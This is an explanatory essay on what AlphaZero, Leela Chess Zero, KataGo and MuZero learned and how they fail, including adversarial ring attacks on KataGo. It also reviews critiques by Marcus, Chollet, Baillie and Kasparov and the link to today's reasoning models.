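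The team started from AlphaZero's search, which in any position chooses one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a set of weights that makes the weighted sum of a layer's activations higher at each step of the chosen line than at the same step of a rejected one. Suppose a layer has just two activations, which are 2 and 1 after the chosen move and 1 and 3 after the rejected one. Putting all the weight on the first activation meets this condition, because 2 is more than 1, but putting it all on the second does not, because 1 is less than 3. A set of weights that meets the condition at every step represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the comparison is reversed. The team preferred sets with as little total weight as possible, to leave out anything irrelevant.

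This procedure produces many candidates, most of them worthless. To select the useful ones, the team tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the finished one in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. To qualify as a student, the earlier version had to agree with the finished one less than 20 percent of the time, a requirement that eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The team then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because they fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

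Student networks trained on examples of one concept improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The examples therefore shared something that a network could learn and apply to new positions.

Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied the lines AlphaZero would have played in them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

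| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(Schut and colleagues give the last gain as 6 points, which does not match their own counts.) Together, the four went from 13 of 52 (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

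In one puzzle, the grandmaster immediately put a bishop on its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would otherwise be losing. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, though giving up a queen for a long-term advantage is rare. Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines such ideas, but admit that it is not clear exactly what unites the examples of this concept. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

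A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other positions, though it had one for the student networks. After seeing a few of AlphaZero's odd solutions, a strong player may simply start looking for odd moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who look for hidden ideas for a living, but they accept that it could explain part of the gain and call the study a proof of concept.

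Even if the grandmasters did learn new ideas, that does not show that AlphaZero understood them. People can learn a lot about the sea from a tide table, which understands nothing. But a tide table contains only what its makers worked out, whereas AlphaZero's programmers did not know the queen sacrifice and could not have put it there. The experiment with student networks is also better evidence than the one with grandmasters that AlphaZero's plans follow a pattern and are not just a list of good moves that the search happened to find.

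### Looking ahead in a single pass

AlphaZero looks ahead by searching through possible moves, but McGrath and colleagues found signs that its network, which evaluates a position in one pass, also looks ahead a little on its own. Using probes, they could predict from the network's activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and the predictions became more accurate in later layers. Training encourages this because the network learns to predict the search's choices, which depend on what happens later in the game.

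In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. They used tactical puzzles with a single best line, chosen to be hard to solve without considering later moves. Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate group of activations for every square, much as a language model does for every word, so the team could alter the activations for one square at a time.

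In this kind of test, researchers run the network on a position, swap in activations it produced for a different position, and measure how much less likely it becomes to choose the right move. Jenner and colleagues found that the squares to which the best line would later move pieces mattered unusually much. They also found parts of the network that carry information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead, meaning Leela's next move after the opponent's reply, with 92 percent accuracy.

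Because the team intervened in the network, their evidence is stronger than McGrath and colleagues'. The 92 percent result shows only that the network contains the information, but the swaps show that its choice of move depends on that information. Interference can damage a network in ways unrelated to chess, as McGrath and colleagues warned, but general damage probably would not fall mainly on squares that become important two moves later.

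Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that Leela's network can process information about the board up to seven moves ahead, though how far varies a great deal with the position. He also found evidence that it considers several possible lines, not just the best one. This complicates comparisons of programs with and without search, because when a network chooses a move "without search", some of what looks like instant judgement may be a short calculation it has learned to carry out internally.

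The network does not always act on that calculation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that Leela "forgets", in which the right move loses out before the network produces its output. The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests to find out whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles or had worked and been overruled. If look-ahead still supports the right move, disrupting it should lower whatever probability that move has left. They concluded, as their subtitle states, that look-ahead is overridden by learned priors, which here are general preferences for some kinds of move over others. A wrong answer from a network is therefore not proof that it missed the right one, just as human players sometimes see a sacrifice and then choose a safer move.

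### The ring that KataGo could not see

Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game showed that a very strong program could badly misjudge a fight, but one game cannot show how serious the problem is. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such failures systematically. They trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that combines a neural network with tree search and plays far better than any human.

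Their adversary won most of its games with one trick. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones formed a large ring, and then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe and played elsewhere until it could no longer save those stones, and losing so many at once decided the game.

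More search did not fix this. The adversary could beat KataGo even when it searched with ten million visits per move, over 6,000 times as many simulations as AlphaGo Zero used per move in training. If the network rates the ring as almost certainly safe, the search it guides will devote few visits to the slow sequence that captures the ring.

One of the researchers, an amateur player, then learned the trick from the adversary and used it without a computer's help. He won convincingly against KataGo and several other superhuman programs, which showed that other programs shared the weakness and that a person could exploit it without a machine's precision. He was far weaker than these programs at ordinary Go, but he beat them because he could see something about the ring that they failed to detect.

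Nobody has fully explained why rings cause trouble. A network of KataGo's type may judge a group by passing information between neighbouring points, and may count the same information again when it comes back around a ring.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from these attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested how well this had worked. They trained an older adversary further against KataGo's December 2023 network, and it won 65 percent of its games when KataGo made 4,096 visits a move. In February 2024 KataGo's developers added positions from that adversary and one other. The researchers then trained a new adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 network when KataGo made 65,536 visits a move.

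Both figures are lower than Wang and colleagues had achieved against an undefended network, and Tseng and colleagues think the extra training made attacks harder and perhaps reduced their variety. It had not removed the weakness. (The newest network in these tests is more than two years old, so they leave open how KataGo would fare in 2026.)

### A different concept, or none?

People who think these programs only match patterns can make a good case from KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups. The rule of capture is the same for a group of any shape. Anyone who has grasped it can count the empty points around a ring as easily as around a line, and beginners do this in their first week. If KataGo's evaluation fails when the stones form a ring, then it was always based on how closely groups resembled those that had survived in its training games, rather than on whether the opponent could capture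 them, though the two usually give the same answer.

The failed defences strengthen this case. New rings beat KataGo networks that had been retrained on examples of rings, though this training should have fixed the problem if the networks had merely lacked experience. Tseng and colleagues note that the attacks differ in the shape inside the ring, but that these differences hardly affect the correct play and are easy for a human to handle. KataGo seems to have learned particular rings, whereas a person who has lost to one recognises the next.

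However, adversaries can test a program more severely than anyone can test a person. They can play game after game against a copy of KataGo that doesn't learn, until they find a way to beat it. Grandmasters have blind spots too. Kasparov and the grandmasters watching him all missed a draw by perpetual check in the second game of the 1997 match against Deep Blue, and nobody concluded from this that they lacked the concept.

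KataGo also judges other groups correctly in positions that have never occurred before. It could not beat professionals otherwise. Whatever it has learned about safe and unsafe groups is general enough to do nearly everything that a concept of capture does for a human player, but it fails in a narrow set of positions where the human concept works. That is good evidence that KataGo's concept differs from ours. It would show that KataGo has no concept at all only if a concept had to work everywhere, and few people's concepts do.

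The pattern-matching account is still right about an important limitation: KataGo and the chess transformer apply what they know to new positions of a familiar kind, but do much less well when a position is unfamiliar in a way that a human player would hardly notice or could quickly allow for. Kasparov needed to see the drawing line only once, while KataGo's developers had to retrain it and still did not get a general fix. The chess transformer's play similarly collapsed in Chess960. If a retrained KataGo defended itself against rings of every shape after seeing only a few, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the rule behind them, but the networks of December 2023 and May 2024 did not do this.

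## Which objections survived AlphaGo, and how have they fared?

KataGo's trouble with rings is a weakness at Go, whereas critics in 2016 mostly accepted that AlphaGo could play Go and argued about what else its method could do. Littman (2016), in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, called the win a relatively narrow achievement three days after the last game. Nielsen (2016), in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, expected far-reaching consequences. He wrote that Deep Blue's technology had proved useful for little besides chess, while AlphaGo captured some elements of human intuition.

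The two hardly disagree, since a program that does only one task can use a method that works for many. But several critics gave reasons to think this method would not work for many other tasks.

### Learning without the rules

In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, Langford, who worked at Microsoft Research, doubted that AlphaGo's method would work even in other board games. Researchers had known for a decade that random rollouts work unusually well in Go, so the method might fail in games where they don't. Langford left this as an open question. It was settled in 2017, when AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and shogi without rollouts.

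AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search used them to work out which position each move would produce. Nobody can supply such rules outside games. Demis Hassabis acknowledged this in December 2018, when he told VentureBeat that board games are "quite easy in some ways", since it is clear how one state leads to the next, and that the real world is much trickier (quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*).

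Eleven months later, DeepMind had a program that could do without the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, called it MuZero. It has three connected parts, all learned:

1. The first turns what the program sees, such as a Go board or a video game screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any points the move would score.
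3. The third takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and an estimate of the result, as AlphaZero's network does.

To look two moves ahead, AlphaZero plays both moves on a simulated board and evaluates the position. MuZero runs its second part once for each move, feeding the first result back in with the second move, and then uses its third part to evaluate the final result. Training never requires the numbers passed between these steps to correspond to a board. It runs MuZero through five consecutive moves of recorded play and compares its predictions at each step with what followed. It then adjusts all three parts to bring the move probabilities closer to the search's, the estimates closer to the later results, and the predicted points closer to the real ones.

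With 800 simulations a move, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its learned substitute for the rules still worked in Go searches of ten seconds, although searches in training had lasted only about a tenth of a second. DeepMind then trained the same algorithm separately on each of 57 Atari video games. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best earlier program in 42 of the games.

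MuZero showed that a program can plan well in a game without being given the rules. During training, though, the real game still enforced those rules, supplying the next position after each move MuZero chose and the result at the end. MuZero could practise as often as DeepMind could afford, and it was always clear how well it had done. The program was also built on the assumption that each move has a single outcome. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance outcomes for future work and did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

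Langford also complained that an earlier DeepMind program, which played Atari games, was unimpressive at roughly a quarter of them. He suspected that it explored only actions close to what it already did, so it missed rewards that took a long series of steps to reach. MuZero's median score across 57 games does not show whether DeepMind had solved this problem, because the median would be the same however low the worst quarter of the scores were.

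### From games to proofs

MuZero's Atari results were still results on games. In the same month as the MuZero paper, Chollet (2019) wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. Planning by search was already used in logistics and chemical synthesis, as Schrittwieser and colleagues mention, but this family of methods is much older and wider than AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

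Chollet's statement is now out of date. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work that used MuZero for rate control in video compression, which means deciding how much data to use for each part of a video. Mathematics is the more striking case. In his essay for the tenth anniversary of the Lee match, Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's search and training methods, and it learned to prove formal mathematical statements, which are written so precisely that a computer can check every step of a proof. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

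AlphaProof is a counterexample to the claim that the method works only for games. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the method needs fixed rules and a clear winner, because each step of a formal proof is either allowed or not, and a finished proof is as definite as a won game. The main difficulty for such a program is probably that a proof can continue in unlimited ways, while a Go player has at most 361 points to choose from.

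Hassabis credits AlphaGo's approach with many other successes, some more closely connected to it than others. AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's algorithms. The version of DeepMind's Gemini model that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad used an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", a phrase too vague to show what the two have in common. Hassabis also says that the confidence the company gained from AlphaGo led to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but he doesn't say that AlphaFold searches as AlphaGo did.

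This is DeepMind's account of its own work, and independent assessments are scarce. In ITPro's *A definitive preview of the AI era*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy in Leeds, called AlphaGo an important precursor of today's language models and said that many people then stopped seeing AI as "a fast calculator". His comments are evidence of AlphaGo's reputation more than of its technical influence. Plaat, an academic who has worked on game programs since he was a student, describes a progression from methods that depend on hand-written knowledge of one game to methods that learn by themselves, which he sees as a move towards "somewhat more general intelligence". He wrote this in 2020, so he was judging by games alone.

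### Does a program need a body?

Jean-Christophe Baillie, founder of the company Novaquark, made a broader objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI* (2016). He admitted that what counts as AI is partly a matter of definition, but denied that AlphaGo's methods would lead to artificial general intelligence. He argued that a generally intelligent machine must work out for itself what things mean, whereas the designers of existing programs provide all the meaning.

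Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI* (2017), by Yuanchao Li, summarizes the rest of Baillie's argument and adds some of Li's own opinions. The argument starts from a puzzle posed by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who tried to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would go from one meaningless word to the next forever. Words have to connect with something other than words, and Baillie thought this requires a body that can act on the world and observe the results. A machine would then have to settle on shared meanings with others, as children do when they learn a language, and it would need its own motives, such as curiosity. Deep learning had worked well only for an earlier stage, finding structure in raw data. Baillie concluded that there is no AI without robotics.

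"All the meaning" is too strong, even for Go programs. DeepMind told AlphaGo Zero what counts as a win but not which positions are good, and it told MuZero even less. But a Go stone doesn't stand for anything outside the game, so Harnad's puzzle hardly arises, and winning can't show that a program could solve it.

Board games, Atari games and formal mathematics don't require a body, so the successes of MuZero and AlphaProof don't test Baillie's prediction about robots. Hassabis now accepts part of Baillie's argument. He writes that a truly general AI needs to understand the physical world, and that DeepMind therefore built Gemini to handle images, audio and video as well as text. Pictures and sounds give a program far more to connect words with than a dictionary does, but Baillie wanted it to act as well as observe.

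### What the programmers built in

DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, denied this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He expressed the dispute as a formula, cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero.

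AlphaGo Zero had plenty of all three. Its programmers built in the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They chose convolution, which uses small filters to let a network recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. The program also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, which is not true of chess. The people who made these choices knew Go well. Ten of the paper's seventeen authors had worked on the first AlphaGo, and another was Fan Hui.

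Marcus described the program accurately, but he was objecting to the lesson DeepMind drew from it, not really to its design. He had been recommending hybrids of neural networks and older techniques such as tree search, and AlphaGo was one. He also said that Go, chess and shogi suit "a brute force, big data approach" because both players can see everything. Here "brute force" refers mostly to the amount of practice, whereas in 1997 it referred to the number of positions searched.

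Marcus made two predictions that MuZero went on to test. He thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more of the human knowledge, and said this seemed indisputable. He also thought that a system able to handle both board games and Atari games would probably need more built-in machinery than either kind of program had used alone. Here is what three of DeepMind's programs started with:

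| | Atari program (2015) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | No | Yes | No |
| Tree search | No | Yes | Yes |
| Convolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Games played | Atari | Go | Atari, Go, chess, shogi |

His prediction about the rules proved wrong less than two years after he made it. His second prediction was half right. MuZero had less built-in knowledge than AlphaGo Zero, but its built-in algorithm was more elaborate, with an extra network in place of the rules and a way of handling points scored during a game.

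The tree search stayed, and Marcus had given it most weight. He guessed that the 2015 Atari program could not have mastered Go, and Schrittwieser and colleagues confirm that methods of that type were still far behind at chess and Go. (Marcus also suspected that DeepMind had tried it and kept quiet about the failure, but he offered no evidence.)

He expected tree search to help little in Atari games because short-term tactics are usually enough. That was roughly true when MuZero was playing. Longer searches improved its scores only slightly, with no further gain after about 100 simulations, and it played well even when it just followed its policy network. Search made more difference in training. On Ms. Pacman, DeepMind trained a version without MuZero's learning method or any search. It learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score.

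Another of Marcus's complaints, that AlphaZero could not apply its skill to related tasks, has lasted better. A person who knows Go can say whether a position is symmetrical, play on a smaller board or try to lose on purpose, but AlphaZero could do none of this without retraining. Ernest Davis had said much the same of Deep Blue in the 1990s, and the objection also applies to MuZero, which learned every game from scratch.

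Marcus wanted researchers to build more knowledge into their systems, and listed ten candidates, including causality and the idea of an enduring object. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told him in a 2017 debate that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus replied in his paper that LeCun's best-known work, on convolution, had succeeded by building something in. He conceded that his positive case was the weaker one, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many tasks.

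### Skill bought with practice

François Chollet, a researcher at Google, thought that testing machines on chess or Go was a mistake. He argued that skill at a task developers know in advance does not measure intelligence, because they can "buy" as much skill as they like. They can do this by writing their own knowledge into the program or by giving it unlimited practice. Chollet named Deep Blue as an extreme example of the first method.

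To show how little practice might prove, Chollet imagined a program that is only a table of situations, each stored with the right action. When the program meets a new situation, it looks up the most similar one. With enough entries, it could master any video game. It would still fail in a situation unlike all the stored ones, and adding more entries of the same kind would not help. The program resembles Block's conversation machine, except that Chollet's can handle small differences between a new situation and a stored one.

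Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, after allowing for what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. By that standard AlphaGo Zero was a poor learner. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero's first training run took 4.9 million. Chollet's definition would also count the professional's teachers and lifetime experience of shapes and space, but those advantages would have to be very large to close the gap. DeepMind later made a version of MuZero that needed less data, but it still used 200 million frames of each Atari game, or nearly 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

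Chollet had an unusual answer to the charge of moving the goalposts. His objection applies to every task that developers can prepare for, so he did not have to wait to see which ones machines would win. When a person plays chess well, others can infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a machine built to play chess, because its play reflects the intelligence of its engineers. Chollet also published a test in advance, which was more definite than anything most critics of Deep Blue had offered. The test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a set of puzzles meant to depend only on knowledge close to what people are born with.

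His argument implies that a program trained by massive practice will be brittle, and his example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of the full game's more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. KataGo's losses involving ring-shaped groups fit the same pattern, as does the chess transformer's much weaker play at Chess960.

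AlphaProof is harder to judge by Chollet's definition, which is based on how well a system copes with tasks its developers did not foresee. Olympiad problems are new every year, so a program that solves them must do more than recognise problems similar to old ones. But AlphaProof's developers knew what kind of problem to expect.

The definition also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the ARC tests as built to resist "memorization and brute force", but warns that they may measure only aptitude at one class of puzzle. If so, a program could do well at ARC without being generally intelligent, as Chollet had said of chess. The paper also criticizes definitions based on performance, some of which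 are so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

### Kasparov changes his mind

Kasparov published two rather different assessments in 2018. In May, in *Intelligent Machines Will Teach Us—Not Replace Us* (Kasparov, 2018), he described his loss to Deep Blue as a victory for the machine's human creators. He wrote that people still had to define every aspect of machines' capabilities and purpose, and that machines able to think for themselves were not close.

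By December, Kasparov had seen AlphaZero's games. In his *Science* editorial, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, Kasparov (2018) wrote that the program "programs itself", so its style reflects the truth about chess and not the prejudices of programmers. He credited its "superior understanding" for its win over Stockfish, which examined far more positions per second, and said that machines can be experts as well as tools for experts.

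Kasparov's two articles conflict less than they seem to. In May he denied that machines have awareness and self-determination, and in December he did not say that AlphaZero has either. He did change his view of where a program's chess knowledge comes from, and he had good evidence, since nobody gave AlphaZero any strategy. His inference that AlphaZero understands chess because it searches few positions is less secure, since a selective program can still have serious blind spots. Kasparov allowed for this, writing that even in a closed system like chess an AI would sometimes fail to detect exceptions to its own rules. He also admitted that he was pleased AlphaZero played in a dynamic, open style like his.

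He forecast that AlphaZero's success might be repeated in any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated". AlphaProof supports this forecast, because a computer can attempt proofs and check them without waiting for anything in the outside world. The condition excludes fields where each trial takes months or where no simulation is accurate enough to learn from. Hassabis had described nearly the same limit in a remark about board games in the same month as the forecast.

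### AlphaGo and today's reasoning models

Language models now often write out many steps of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do this partly by reinforcement learning. Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero to reason, but he does not say which.

The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, in which Jang explains how to rebuild AlphaGo with modern tools, describes a large difference between how language models and AlphaGo learn. A language model may produce more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, before it reaches an answer. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the only training signal is whether the answer was right, so the training has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. AlphaGo's tree search suggests a better move at every turn, which the network can then learn to predict, so a game of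 200 moves supplies 200 training signals instead of one.

The first AlphaGo also used the simpler method, to train the policy network that learned from its own games. Training a language model this way is brute force in the loose sense, more so than training AlphaGo Zero was, because the model needs so many attempts to learn which steps helped. But Jang is comparing the efficiency of training, and unlike the critics of 1997, he does not use the comparison to predict what the models will be unable to do.
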